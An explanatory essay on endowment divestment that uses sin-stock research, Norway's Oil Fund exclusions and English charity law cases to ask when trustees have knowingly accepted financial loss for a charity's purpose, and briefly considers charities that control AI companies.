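# Endowment Divestment as a Precedent for Trustees Accepting Financial Loss for a Charitable Purpose

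## Trustees, endowments and the question of giving up money for a purpose

In endowment divestment, a university, foundation, church or other charity sells investments because it objects to what the companies do. Campaigners have pressed charities to do this since the 1970s, first over apartheid in South Africa, later over tobacco, and more recently over oil, gas and coal. Some charities have agreed and many have refused. Trustees, who are legally bound to manage a charity's assets for its purposes, usually have to assume that more money will serve those purposes better, and selling out of a profitable industry can leave the charity with less. Every divestment therefore raises the question of whether the trustees believed they were giving up money and, if so, what for. Public debate tends to skip this question.

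### Endowments and the people who run them

An endowment is a pool of assets that a charity holds mainly to invest, so that the returns pay for its work. According to the American Council on Education's *Understanding College and University Endowments* (2024), American universities typically spend about 4 to 5 percent of the pool's value each year and reinvest enough of the remaining return to keep pace with rising costs. NACUBO, the association of American university business officers, surveyed 657 institutions for the 2025 fiscal year. Together they held $944.3 billion and withdrew $33.4 billion, almost half of it for student financial aid. The median endowment was $253.6 million.

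A university's classrooms are programme assets, not part of its endowment. A charity holds programme assets mainly to carry out its purpose rather than to earn a return, though some holdings do both and are hard to classify. An endowment is made up of separate funds with different uses. The American law professors Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2026) report in *Divesting University Endowments* that Harvard's endowment combines more than 14,000 funds. Donors tied most of that money to particular ends, such as a scholarship, a professorship or research on one disease. English law has a related category, permanent endowment, which a charity must keep rather than spend.

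Every charity exists for a charitable purpose, the public aim it legally serves. The law recognises a fairly short list of such aims (relieving poverty, advancing education or religion, promoting health, and other purposes that benefit the community), which goes back to an English statute of 1601. A particular charity's purpose is usually narrower and is set out in its founding documents. Northwestern University's charter, for instance, requires its trustees to hold its property "solely for the purposes of education". Religious universities and a few secular ones often state something wider, but most universities have no general mandate to improve the world with their money. The link between the purpose and a particular investment may be obvious for a charity with a single cause, such as preventing cancer, but it seldom is for a university.

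The trustees have overall responsibility for all this. The Charity Commission's *Total return investment for permanently endowed charities* lists governors, directors and members of a management committee among their titles. Many charities, including most American universities, are companies with directors rather than trusts in the strict sense. In England and Wales, the Charity Commission notes, the directors of charitable companies still count as charity trustees under the Charities Act 2011. "Trustee" is a convenient word for both these directors and the trustees of a trust.

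Shareholders can sue the directors of an ordinary company, and beneficiaries can sue the trustees of a family trust, but a charity's trustees owe their duties to a purpose, which cannot sue. In the United States the state attorney general has traditionally enforced those duties instead. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff describe this supervision as thin, because attorneys general have small budgets for it and little to gain politically from most cases. Others can sometimes sue too, including a dissenting board member or, in a majority of states, a donor who gave money for a restricted use. A court can block or unwind a decision. It may also be able to make trustees repay a loss themselves, although many states protect unpaid directors from that. In the 1990s New York's attorney general sued the board members of Adelphi University over excessive pay and weak financial controls, and they agreed to resign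 and to pay $1.5 million. That case did not involve divestment, on which American courts have decided very little.

In England and Wales, the Charity Commission regulates charities and publishes guidance on how trustees should invest. Trustees can also ask the High Court to approve an investment policy before they adopt it, as the trustees of two charitable trusts did in the Butler-Sloss case, decided in 2022.

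### Why money comes first by default

The presumption in favour of money is practical. The Charity Commission's *Charities and investment matters* explains that trustees usually try to maximise returns "so that the resulting funds are available for the charity's purposes". Money can pay for a scholarship, a laboratory or a food parcel, whichever the charity needs, while owning or not owning shares in a particular company rarely can.

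The argument is stronger over long periods, because trustees of an endowment act for people who will need the charity decades from now, and small differences in return compound. The American Council on Education gives the example of a professorship that a donor could have endowed fifty years ago with about $700,000. If the university had spent all the income and kept only the original sum, the fund would now fall far short of paying a professor's salary. If the median American endowment in the NACUBO survey lost one percent of its value, about $2.5 million, then at the average spending rate of 4.9 percent the university would have roughly $124,000 less to spend every year, and some $59,000 of that would otherwise have gone to student aid.

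The presumption has exceptions. The judge in Butler-Sloss wrote that trustees further their purposes through investment in a way "normally achieved by maximising the financial returns", a passage that the Charity Commission's *Update on investment guidance following Butler-Sloss case* reproduces, and "normally" leaves room for cases where an investment works against the purpose itself. Still, the default has a practical consequence for anyone reading the record. Investing only for risk and return is, in Schanzenbach and Sitkoff's phrase, "practically speaking a fiduciary safe harbor", meaning that trustees who do it run little legal risk. A board that keeps its tobacco shares for the dividends rarely has to defend itself in law, whereas a board that sells them on principle may have to. Boards that sell therefore have a reason to describe the sale as a financial decision whatever actually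 moved them. (The two professors are not neutral on the wider question. They have also written an article arguing that university trustees should say no to divestment. But the point about incentives does not depend on their view of the merits.)

### What counts as divestment

Definitions of divestment differ in breadth. In *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (2013), Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury treat it as a socially motivated decision to withhold capital from firms engaged in something the investor finds reprehensible. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff use the word for any reliance on a nonfinancial factor, including steering money towards favoured causes, because a dollar placed in one investment has to come out of another. For the campaigns that universities and churches have faced, the useful meaning is selling, or refusing to buy, an investment for a reason other than its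 risk and return. An exclusion is a standing rule that keeps a company or an industry out of the portfolio. Without one, the charity's managers could buy the same shares back a year after selling them.

Divestment differs from ordinary selling in its motive. Suppose two funds sell identical coal shares on the same morning, one because its managers expect carbon taxes to wipe out the company's profits, and the other because its trustees think it wrong to profit from burning coal and would have sold at any price. Only the second fund has divested. The same distinction applies to "ESG" investing, which uses environmental, social and governance information about companies. It counts as divestment when the investor uses that information to screen out an industry on principle, but not when the aim is a better return.

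Boards often give both ethical and financial reasons for divesting, and an outsider may be unable to tell which reason was decisive. The difference matters because trustees who sincerely think an industry is a bad investment do not believe they are sacrificing anything by leaving it.

The main divestment campaigns span about fifty years. Students across the United States campaigned over South Africa in the 1970s and 1980s, as Tufts University's *Apartheid Divestment Campaigns* recounts. Health organisations began selling tobacco shares in the 1980s, and the best-known university decisions on tobacco came between about 1990 and the early 2000s. Divestment over the war in Darfur, in western Sudan, mostly took place from 2005 to 2007. Nichols, in *Fossil fuel companies cannot afford to ignore divestment trend*, dates the start of the fossil-fuel campaign to 2012. Demands to sell shares linked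 to Israel, including those of arms manufacturers that supply it, spread across campuses during the Israel-Hamas war that began in October 2023. Ansar and colleagues found that such campaigns tend to move from religious groups and public bodies close to the issue, to universities and cities, and then to large pension funds and investors abroad.

The record of divestment decisions is now also useful to charities that control AI companies, as the OpenAI Foundation does. Suppose the directors of such a charity concluded that the company ought to delay a product or slow its research for the sake of safety. The company would probably earn less, which would reduce the value of the charity's stake and the amount it could give away. The directors, and anyone considering suing them, would want to know whether trustees had ever knowingly accepted a financial loss for their charity's purpose, and what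 had happened to them. Divestment is an obvious place to look because hundreds of boards have faced a demand to put something ahead of returns, and many of them answered in writing.

### When a divestment is a real precedent

Most of those answers will not help such a charity, because a board that sold a few shares and expected no loss has shown little about accepting one. A divestment is a precedent for knowingly accepting a cost only if it meets four conditions.

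1. The trustees expected a loss when they made the decision.
2. They acknowledged the loss, in their minutes, in a public statement or before a court.
3. Their reason was the charity's own purpose.
4. The loss was material, and the decision survived once the trustees knew its size.

Expecting a loss and acknowledging it are separate conditions, because a board can privately receive an adviser's forecast of a loss and still tell the public that the sale will cost nothing. Later trustees cannot easily cite such a sale as a precedent for accepting a loss, since the board denied there would be one.

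The condition about purpose excludes more cases than it might seem to. It rules out sales made because students have occupied a building or because trustees personally dislike an industry. Less obviously, it also rules out sales made to keep donors happy. A board that sells for that reason may be acting properly, but it is giving up investment income to protect donations, which is a financial judgment rather than a sacrifice for the charity's purpose.

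There is no agreed threshold for when a loss is material. The most sensible comparison is probably with the charity's annual spending, because that is what a loss eventually reduces. A loss of several percent of the annual budget would force a board to choose between things it wanted to do, while a loss of a few hundredths of a percent would be too small to notice. The decision must also survive because a board loses no money on the day it agrees to a forecast loss, and keeping to the decision is harder years later, when the board sees the actual figure.

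The four conditions do not settle whether a decision was lawful. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff imagine an environmental charity whose exclusion of fossil fuels adds a percentage point a year in costs and shrinks its portfolio to ten holdings, and they think its trustees would struggle to justify that. Those trustees could still meet all four conditions, while a lawful sale that cost nothing would meet hardly any. Evidence is also limited, because university endowments do not have to disclose their investments comprehensively, and some of the divestment claims that Schanzenbach and Sitkoff examined were confusing or even misleading. If the record does not show whether a condition was met, the case is unproven, and it is safer not to count it.

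An invented charity shows what a pass looks like. It exists to restore polluted rivers, has an endowment of $250 million and spends about $12 million a year. Its trustees consider excluding mining and chemical companies, and their adviser estimates that this will lower returns by 0.4 percentage points, or $1 million a year, about a twelfth of the budget. The trustees accept the estimated loss because these companies cause the pollution that the charity pays to clean up. They record the estimate and their reason in the minutes and share both with donors in the annual report. After five years, a review finds a shortfall of a little over $5 million, and the trustees vote to keep the exclusion. If mining shares had slumped instead, the trustees' willingness to accept a loss would have been just as genuine, but the case would be a weaker precedent because that willingness would not have been tested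 over time.

Suppose a college has an endowment of $600 million. After a long student campaign it sells $30 million of oil shares, and its president announces that oil is a poor long-term investment and that the college will lose nothing by selling. Over the next four years the oil shares double, while the investments that replaced them rise by a quarter. The college is $22.5 million worse off than if it had kept the shares, which is about three-quarters of a year's spending from the endowment. When the trustees see the figure, they move the money into an index fund that holds the whole market, including oil companies. The trustees had expected no loss, gave a financial reason for selling, and changed course when they saw the loss. The case therefore shows only that they were wrong about oil, though both supporters and critics of divestment might cite it as an example of a college that gave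 up a large sum for its principles.

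## How excluding an industry costs an endowment money

The invented college lost $22.5 million because oil shares rose faster than the investments that replaced them. Excluding an industry can cost an endowment money in three other ways. It spreads the fund's risk over fewer companies, it may raise fees, and it may force the trustees to drop good outside managers who refuse to exclude the industry. Trustees can roughly estimate each of these costs before they vote. The industry's own returns are the natural place to start, but fees and managers probably matter more for many American endowments.

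### The formula and an example

Suppose trustees sell an industry's shares and spread the proceeds across everything else they hold. Investors call the return they then give up each year the return drag:

return drag = industry's weight × (industry's return − return on the rest of the portfolio)

The return lost by excluding an industry is the industry's share of the portfolio's value multiplied by the gap between the industry's return and the return on the rest of the portfolio. Before the sale, the portfolio earns a weighted average of the two returns, and afterwards it earns only the return on the rest. If the industry does worse than the rest, the exclusion raises the portfolio's return.

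If a $1 billion endowment has 2 percent of its money, or $20 million, in an industry that beats the rest of the portfolio by 3 percentage points a year, excluding that industry lowers the endowment's annual return by 0.06 points, or $600,000. At the 4.9 percent average spending rate in the NACUBO survey, the endowment spends $49 million a year, so the exclusion costs it a little over 1 percent of its annual spending.

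The loss compounds if the gap in returns persists. If the industry returns 10 percent a year and everything else returns 7 percent, $20 million left in the industry grows to about $135 million in twenty years, before any spending. The same money in the rest of the portfolio grows to about $77 million. The $57 million difference is only about 1.5 percent of what the whole fund would then be worth.

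The loss from holding fewer companies is much smaller. A portfolio without the industry will land above or below the market in most years, and investors in theory earn no extra return for bearing that added risk. If the gap between the industry and the rest typically swings by 20 points a year, a 2 percent exclusion makes the portfolio stray from the market by about 0.4 points (2 percent of 20). If shares also earn 5 points a year more than safe assets, and the market's own returns typically swing by 15 points, the investor would need an extra return of 5 × (√(1 + (0.4/15)²) − 1), or about 0.002 points, to make up for the added risk. That is some $18,000 a year for the billion-dollar fund. Hong and Kacperczyk (2009), in *The price of sin*, also call this cost small for alcohol, tobacco and gambling shares, because there are so few such companies. But the cost rises with the square of the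 industry's weight, so excluding an industry that made up 10 percent of the portfolio would cost about $440,000 a year on the same assumptions.

### Fees and outside managers

A fund that screens out an industry may charge a higher fee than one that does not, and the fee applies to every dollar invested, including money that would never have gone into the industry. An extra 9.5 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point) on the whole $1 billion endowment would cost $950,000 a year, more than one and a half times the return drag. The trustees would recover that only if the $20 million of excluded shares lagged the rest of the portfolio by 4.75 percentage points every year. They can reduce the cost by screening only the part of the endowment that holds the industry. If that part is $200 million, the extra fee is $190,000 a year.

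Schanzenbach and Sitkoff argue that divestment costs more to carry out than it used to because American endowments now rely on outside managers. A university that holds shares in its own name can exclude a company by selling its shares and telling staff not to buy them back. An outside manager typically pools money from many investors and picks the investments for all of them, so a single university cannot remove a company from the fund. It can ask the manager to change the fund, pay for a separate account that follows its own rules, or take its money out.

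Leaving a manager who will not exclude oil can be the largest of these costs. If an endowment has $100 million with a manager who beats the available alternatives by 1.5 percentage points a year after fees, leaving would cost it $1.5 million a year. With 4 percent of the manager's fund in oil shares, the endowment would avoid only $4 million of them. The trustees cannot be sure that the manager's success will last, so a cautious board might assume a much smaller loss.

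Hong and Kacperczyk cite a 2003 study by Geczy, Stambaugh and Levin that estimated the cost of a narrower choice of funds for an investor trying to build the best possible portfolio out of mutual funds. Restricting that investor to funds with social objectives cost the equivalent of 30 basis points a month if the investor thought broad market patterns explained returns, and more than 100 if the investor believed in managers' skill. These costs are very large, but they come from a period with fewer such funds and assume that the investor puts everything into them. The difference between the two figures is more useful to trustees, because a board that believes it can pick exceptional managers, as the boards of many large endowments do, has to believe that a smaller choice of managers is costly.

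A board can avoid nearly all of this cost by excluding an industry only from its direct holdings. If direct holdings are 5 percent of the billion-dollar endowment and the industry makes up 2 percent of them, the exclusion covers $1 million of shares. With the same 3-point gap in annual returns, the cost is $30,000 a year.

### What excluded industries have earned

The formula needs a forecast of the gap in returns, and the best-known research on that gap concerns "sin stocks", the shares of alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies. Hong and Kacperczyk compared American sin stocks with companies in similar industries from 1965 to 2006. A portfolio that bought sin stocks and bet against the comparable companies earned 26 basis points a month after adjusting for market risk, company size, valuation and recent price trends. Comparing individual companies with similar characteristics gave 29 basis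 points.

Their explanation is that institutions such as pension funds and universities avoid these companies. Institutions held about 23 percent of the typical sin stock, compared with 28 percent of comparable stocks. With fewer willing buyers, the shares trade at lower prices, so those who buy them get more profit for each dollar invested. Buyers also want a higher return for the risk of lawsuits. If this is right, investors who exclude an industry give up part of its returns to those who don't, and the amount grows as more investors exclude it.

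Tobacco accounts for only some of the result, since the other sin stocks still beat their comparables by 21 basis points a month, or about 2.5 percent a year. Hong and Kacperczyk suspected that tobacco's high returns were partly luck, because the industry's profits and lawsuits may have turned out better than investors had feared. They therefore also looked at the prices of sin stocks, which were 15 to 20 percent lower relative to measures such as book value than those of similar companies. That discount implied an extra return of about 2 percent a year, or $400,000 a year on a 2 percent holding in the billion-dollar fund.

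Unadjusted figures are far larger. *Social Screens and Systematic Investor Boycott Risk* cites a study by Fabozzi, Ma and Oliphant in which a portfolio of sin stocks returned 19.02 percent a year from 1970 to 2007, while the market returned 7.87 percent. An 11-point gap would have cost the billion-dollar fund about $2.2 million a year. But a raw comparison cannot show how much of the gap arose because the companies were unpopular and how much because they were risky, small or unusually profitable.

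Later researchers argued that profitability explained most of the extra return on sin stocks. Blitz and Fabozzi, in *Sin Stocks Revisited* (2017), found that sin-stock returns were fully in line with known factors, which are traits associated with higher returns across the whole market. The important factors were high profitability and restrained investment. Swedroe, in *Sin Stocks Are Profitable*, reports a similar result from Richey. Vice stocks returned 2.5 to 2.9 percent a year more than expected under older models, but the excess fell to 0.1 percent when Richey added profitability and investment to the model.

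Given this finding, an endowment that sells tobacco shares and buys the rest of the market can still expect to earn less, because it swaps very profitable companies for average ones. But the trustees could avoid most of that loss by buying more of other companies with the same traits. If Hong and Kacperczyk are right, no choice of replacements will avoid most of it, because the extra return is a reward for owning what other investors refuse to own.

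Researchers still disagree about how much extra return sin stocks earn. In *Shunned Stocks and Market States*, Han, Li and Onishchenko (2021) kept the original definition of sin stocks and extended the data to cover 1963 to 2018. After adjusting for seven factors, they still found an excess return of 43 basis points a month. It was larger in 2009–2018 than before, which they attribute to the growth of ethical investing. Part of the disagreement may come from which companies researchers include, since some studies add weapons, sex-related businesses or nuclear power. A board forecasting its costs would do better to use a range, from almost nothing to several percentage points a year, than any single premium.

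These results also do not automatically apply to oil, gas and coal. Shunning an industry raises its future returns only if enough investors do it to lower the share price, and campaigns often attract too few. Hong and Kacperczyk mention work by Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), who found that the boycott over apartheid had little discernible effect on the value of companies with South African operations. For fossil fuels, the measured gap in returns has depended heavily on the dates. American oil shares fell in 2020 while the wider market rose, so a fund that dropped them at the start of that year was ahead of the market by the end of it. By the end of 2022, after energy prices had jumped, the same fund was behind.

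The cost is hard to measure by comparing the returns of universities that have divested with those that have not, though this looks like a more direct test. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff found few broad divestments to study, even from South Africa. If an exclusion covers half a percent of an endowment, a 10-point gap in returns changes the total return by 0.05 points, which would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between endowments' returns.

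### Norway's published figures

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, usually called the Oil Fund, offers a better measurement. The fund invests the country's oil wealth and is worth about $2.1 trillion. It is a state fund, not a charity, and Norway's parliament and finance ministry set its rules. Under the rules in force until November 2025, an independent Council on Ethics recommended companies for exclusion and the central bank, Norges Bank, decided. Some companies were excluded for their products, such as tobacco or certain weapons, and others for their conduct.

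NBIM, the investment arm of Norway's central bank, compares the share index that the fund follows with the same index without exclusions. *Responsible investment 2025* has the latest results. It also covers "risk-based divestments", which are financial decisions and not divestment in the sense used here, because NBIM sells its shares in a company when it expects problems such as corruption or pollution to hurt the company's value.

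| Decision | Period | Effect on share returns, total | Effect per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusions for products | 2006–2025 | −3.51 points | −0.04 points |
| Exclusions for conduct | 2006–2025 | +1.10 points | +0.01 points |
| All ethical exclusions | 2006–2025 | −2.42 points | −0.03 points |
| Risk-based divestments | 2012–2025 | +0.68 points | +0.01 points |

Excluding weapons manufacturers caused most of the loss and excluding tobacco companies caused some of it, while excluding companies for severe environmental damage raised returns. Among the risk-based sales, those linked to climate change added 0.36 points. These included sales of coal mining and coal power companies, but NBIM picked the companies one by one, so the gain doesn't show how dropping fossil fuels altogether would affect returns.

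An annual loss of 0.03 percentage points would cost a $1 billion share portfolio $300,000. A university with the same exclusion list would probably lose more, because Norway's sovereign wealth fund can exclude companies unusually cheaply. Outside managers held only 5 percent of its money at the end of 2025. The calculation by NBIM, the fund's manager, compares two indexes, so it leaves out fees and the effect of forgoing any outside managers the fund might have had to give up.

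The total loss has also grown. When the fund was worth about $1 trillion, a headline in the trade publication Responsible Investor, *NBIM takes 1.3% hit for ethical investments*, put the loss at roughly half the present figure. Shares in defence companies have since boomed, and the investment magazine IPE reports that this has made it harder for investors to justify excluding them.

### Why a forecast and a result can disagree

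The return gap measured over a period is only one of the many possible outcomes that a forecast averages, so it can differ widely from the forecast. Suppose the industry in the billion-dollar example beats the rest by 3 points a year on average, and the gap typically swings by 20 points from year to year. Over ten years, the measured average gap will tend to differ from the true average by about 6.3 points (20 divided by the square root of ten). The industry then has a nearly one-in-three chance of lagging over the decade, in which case the exclusion would show a profit even though the trustees were right to expect a loss. Distinguishing a 3-point gap from zero with ordinary statistical confidence would take almost 180 years of data.

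In 2018 NBIM sold its shares in a steel producer with a poor safety and environmental record because it expected them to do badly. The shares kept pace with the market for several years and then did slightly better, so the sale looked like a small mistake. By 2025 they had fallen behind, and the sale had earned the fund 115 million kroner.

Forecasts and measurements may also include different things. An adviser who assumes that the market prices every industry fairly will always forecast a loss, because the forecast will include fees and lost diversification but no gap in returns. Someone who measures returns afterwards may find a gain. An adviser who projects the past returns of tobacco shares into the future will forecast a much larger loss than either.

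The forecast is better evidence than the actual result of whether trustees knowingly gave up money, because a board that learned of a loss only afterwards never had the chance to refuse it. Norway made money by excluding companies for their conduct, but that result doesn't show how much it would have been willing to lose to exclude them.

Keeping an exclusion after learning that it has lost money is stronger evidence that trustees accept a loss, though not as strong as it looks. Buying the shares back would not recover that money, so by staying out the trustees accept only the losses they expect from then on. A board that thinks the industry will no longer outperform expects none. The same difficulty applies to the losses that Californian public funds have measured on tobacco. The most useful record would be of a review in which trustees saw the past loss, received a new forecast of further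 losses, and voted to keep the exclusion.

### Norway's pause over technology shares

Norway came close to such a review in 2025. The fund had published the cost of its exclusions and kept the exclusions in place for years, and in 2021 parliament had unanimously affirmed that earning returns and avoiding serious ethical violations were equally important. Then in August 2025 the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar over the use of the company's bulldozers in Gaza. According to Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025), the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, feared that the sale would set a "template", because large technology companies also worked for the Israeli government. The fund's technology holdings at risk were worth as much as $230 billion.

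On 4 November Norway's parliament voted 85 to 17 to pause the rules, aiming to keep the fund a "broad, global index fund", according to European Pensions' *Norway’s parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG*. The country kept its existing list of excluded companies. Under the terms in the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025), Norges Bank stopped adding to that list, while the Council on Ethics went on monitoring companies and passing on what it found. The bank could still question companies, vote its shares and sell for reasons within its ordinary mandate. It could also readmit companies it had already excluded.

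The fund's technology shares, worth $230 billion, made up about 11 percent of its value. If they had gone on to outperform the rest of the fund by 3 percentage points a year, selling them would, by this formula, have cost about 0.33 points, or $6.9 billion, a year. Until then, exclusions had reduced the fund's share returns at roughly a tenth of that yearly rate. If technology shares had lagged by 3 points, selling would have saved the same amount. Stoltenberg was concerned that the rules might force the fund to sell its most profitable shares.

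The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules* (2025) reports that Stoltenberg also said the United States had publicly conveyed its concerns about the Caterpillar sale, so the pause was not purely a refusal to accept a financial loss. It still suggests that the owner's twenty years of accepting a loss of 0.03 points a year are a poor guide to what it will do when the possible loss is many times larger.

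A government committee led by Svein Gjedrem, a former head of Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, delivered its proposals on 15 October 2026. *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), sets out the main ones. Norges Bank would normally try to influence a company before excluding it, and the Council on Ethics would assess companies but no longer recommend what to do about them. The fund could also invest in nuclear-weapons producers based in recognised nuclear states allied with Norway.

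Tveitdal (2026), in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*, reports that the committee would let financial considerations outweigh ethical ones in some cases, on the grounds that extensive exclusions could limit the fund's opportunities and weaken its long-term return. It would keep the existing rules on coal and greenhouse-gas emissions. Schjerva (2026), in *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?*, objects that the largest technology companies could become "too big to exclude". The committee set no threshold for when a company's size should count, and Schjerva points out that the larger a company's weight in the index, the easier it becomes to argue for keeping it.

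Several parties that the minority Labour government relies on for support immediately attacked the nuclear-weapons proposal. A public hearing comes next, followed by a government proposal, according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026). The Council on Ethics notes that the temporary rules stay in force until parliament decides, so for now Norges Bank can take companies off the exclusion list but cannot add any.

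## The Bishop of Oxford case and the advice English trustees took from it

English charity trustees can't rewrite the law when a possible loss grows too large, as Norway's parliament could rewrite its fund's rules, so a board that has estimated the cost of an exclusion still needs to know whether it may accept that cost. From 1991 to 2022, trustees and their lawyers relied mainly on one High Court judgment for the answer, *Harries v Church Commissioners*, known as the Bishop of Oxford case. The judge, Sir Donald Nicholls, wrote that some charities should avoid certain investments even at a significant loss, but that this would hardly ever happen.

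### Cowan v Scargill and the miners' pensions

The best-known earlier ruling on trustees who put a cause ahead of returns concerned the mineworkers' pension scheme. The National Union of Mineworkers nominated half of the scheme's trustees, including Arthur Scargill. The five union trustees refused to approve an investment plan unless it excluded overseas companies and the oil and gas industries, which competed with coal. The other trustees sued them. Scargill, who argued the case himself, said that such investments went against union policy and would damage the coal industry, and that he could keep objecting even if the fund lost money by it. Sir Robert Megarry decided the case in April 1984, according to ICLR's *Cowan and Others v. Scargill and Others* (1984), though lawyers date it by the 1985 law report.

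Megarry ruled against the union trustees. The Law Commission, in *Background Material on the Law of Pension Investment* (2016), explains that he required trustees to put their beneficiaries first. When a trust exists to pay people money, he held, their best interests are "normally their best financial interests". Many of the scheme's beneficiaries were retired miners, or the widows and children of miners who had died, and he thought their connection to the coal industry's fortunes was too remote to justify the exclusions. Trustees who avoided an industry on political grounds would be hard to criticise if the replacement investments were equally good, but would normally be open to criticism if the replacements were worse.

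Megarry left one narrow exception. If all the beneficiaries of a trust were adults with strict moral views who condemned alcohol, tobacco and armaments, they might prefer a smaller income to a larger one from sources they thought evil. Their trustees could then accept less on their behalf. Megarry expected such cases to be very rare, and the trustees would bear a heavy burden of proof. Some lawyers later gave the whole judgment little weight. In 2005 the law firm Freshfields called it "not a reliable legal authority", partly because Scargill had represented himself.

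Charity trustees cannot easily use Megarry's exception, because it depends on people who can agree to receive less. Mr Justice Green (2022), in *Butler-Sloss and ors v Charity Commission for England and Wales and anor*, points out that a charity has no beneficiaries who can give that consent. But charity trustees can argue that a profitable investment conflicts with their charity's purpose. Pension trustees lack this argument, because a pension scheme exists to pay money and a profitable oil share helps it do so. Profitable tobacco shares, by contrast, may pay for a cancer charity's research while the companies' products cause the disease.

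A few years after Cowan, Scotland's Court of Session ruled on divestment itself in *Martin v City of Edinburgh District Council*. The council had pulled its trust funds out of South Africa under its policy of being "an apartheid-free authority". The court held that the council had failed in its duty as trustee because the councillors had applied an existing policy without taking professional advice or considering whether the decision was in the beneficiaries' best interests. The judges did not say that leaving South Africa was necessarily wrong. On that reasoning, a board that divests without asking what it will cost is in a weaker legal position than one that considers the cost and accepts it.

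### What the bishop wanted and why he lost

Richard Harries, the Bishop of Oxford, later described himself as "just a troublesome priest with a pension" who was determined to do something about apartheid, according to Civil Society's *Lord Richard Harries, 1936-2026* (2026). Harries, himself a Church Commissioner, and two other priests sued the Commissioners, who managed much of the Church of England's wealth. The Commissioners' charitable object was to give financial help to the clergy, which was narrower than the Church's mission. Their fund was permanent endowment.

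The Commissioners already excluded armaments, gambling, tobacco, alcohol and newspaper companies, which together with other exclusions came to about 13 percent of listed UK companies by value. They also had a policy on South Africa, but Harries thought it too weak. He and the other priests proposed a stricter plan that would have excluded about 37 percent. The Commissioners replied that such a portfolio would be much less balanced and diversified, and the arithmetic supports them. The cost of lost diversification rises with the square of the excluded share, so it would have been about eight times as high under the stricter plan.

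Harries did not ask the court to order the sale of any shares. He asked for two general declarations, neither of which mentioned South Africa:

- that the Commissioners had to have regard to the object of promoting the Christian faith through the Church of England
- that they could not act in a way incompatible with that object

Nicholls refused both declarations. He thought "have regard to" so loose that it would "mean all things to all men", and he said the existing exclusions showed that the Commissioners already had the object in mind. He said a ban on incompatible acts would not help them when Christians disagreed about whether an investment was incompatible, as they did over South Africa in 1991. He held that, given this disagreement, the Commissioners were right not to favour one moral view where doing so risked a significant financial loss. The court upheld the cheaper of two policies,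 so the decision itself is no precedent for accepting a material cost.

### When trustees could depart from maximum return

Nicholls also set out general principles, which had far more influence than his decision. These were *obiter dicta*, remarks that later judges may respect but need not follow. He began from the rule that trustees must use all their powers to further the charity's purposes. Most charities need money, so the "starting point" is to seek the maximum return consistent with commercial prudence. He said trustees should usually choose investments on ordinary financial criteria alone, but described some "comparatively rare" situations in which they could do otherwise.

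One exception was when a company's business directly conflicted with the charity's purpose. The judge's examples were a cancer research charity with tobacco shares, a temperance charity with brewery shares and a Quaker charity with shares in arms companies.

He also let trustees avoid an investment that would drive away supporters or make the people the charity serves unwilling to accept its help. Gamblers might stop coming to an addiction clinic that owned casino shares, for instance. Trustees had to weigh such harm against the returns they would give up, and the greater the financial risk, the more certain they had to be of the harm.

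Moral objections had less force, because trustees could accommodate people who thought on moral grounds that an investment conflicted with the charity's objects only if this involved no "risk of significant financial detriment". In English law, financial detriment means money a charity loses, or risks losing, through an investment choice. Trustees could not use investments for "making moral statements at the expense of the charity".

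So moral objections alone never justified a significant loss. Keeping donors could, but only as a financial judgment. Few charities with ordinary share portfolios are likely to have clients who refuse help because of how the charity invests. A board that wanted to cite Nicholls for knowingly accepting a loss for its charity's purpose would therefore almost always have to rely on what he wrote about investments that directly conflict with that purpose.

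### A duty or a choice

Nicholls wrote that trustees who were satisfied that a company's business conflicted with their charity's objects "should not so invest". The logical conclusion was that they should avoid the company even if the charity would probably suffer "significant financial detriment". He called this legally sound but "unlikely to arise in practice". He found it hard to think of an exclusion of this kind that would leave trustees with too few investments for a properly diversified portfolio.

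He was probably right about his own examples, because excluding one small industry reduces returns only slightly. But his reassurance did not cover fees or the loss of good managers, and he was thinking of single industries. A charity that exists to limit climate change might find that investing in oil, coal, steel, cement, beef and palm oil all conflicts with its purpose, and avoiding all of them could be expensive.

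Lawyers disagreed over whether "should" meant "must". The wording favoured a duty, since Nicholls told trustees to follow his reasoning even if it led to a significant loss. But he presented direct conflict as a departure from the starting point of maximum return, and a starting point suggests something for trustees to weigh. He had also refused to declare that the Commissioners could not act incompatibly with their object, which would have been odd if the law already prohibited it. Green drew the same inference in 2022, holding that trustees have discretion even over direct conflicts. Macfarlanes' *Responsible investment and charities* quotes another passage from the case, which refers to circumstances in which trustees are "bound or entitled" to accept a financial disadvantage for ethical reasons, without distinguishing between the two.

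Whether exclusion was a duty or a choice would matter to a lung charity whose money was in an index fund that included tobacco companies. If it was a duty, the trustees were already in breach, however much it would cost to leave the fund, whereas if it was a choice, they could weigh the cost and stay. But trustees who left and then lost a lot of money would have been safer under a duty, because nobody could have criticised them for obeying it.

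### The Charity Commission's guidance

The Charity Commission had to turn these passages into guidance for about 170,000 charities, most of them small. It published an earlier version of the guidance, known as CC14, in 2004 (Unwin, *CC14*, 2012). In October 2011 it published the edition that trustees used for most of the decade before Butler-Sloss. (Green's judgment dates this edition to 2014, but the 2011 date comes from the publication history of *Investing charity money* (2011), as the guidance is now called.) The Commission revised the guidance in 2016 to cover a new power to make social investments.

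Any charity could invest ethically, the Commission told trustees, even if it might earn a lower return, but they had to show why this was in the charity's best interests. The law permitted three reasons:

1. An investment conflicts with the charity's aims.
2. The charity might otherwise lose supporters or beneficiaries.
3. The policy causes no significant financial detriment.

The Commission treated exclusion as a choice, writing that the law "permits" these reasons. The reasons were alternatives, so a charity that relied on a conflict with its aims did not also have to show that it would avoid a significant loss. But readers could easily miss this. Withers' *England & Wales High Court judgement* (2022) summarises the guidance as if the limit on significant detriment applied to ethical investment in general. The Commission also told trustees to weigh lower returns against the risk of alienating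 supporters or damaging the charity's reputation. It did not mention there the harm an investment might do to the charity's purpose, or give a figure for "significant".

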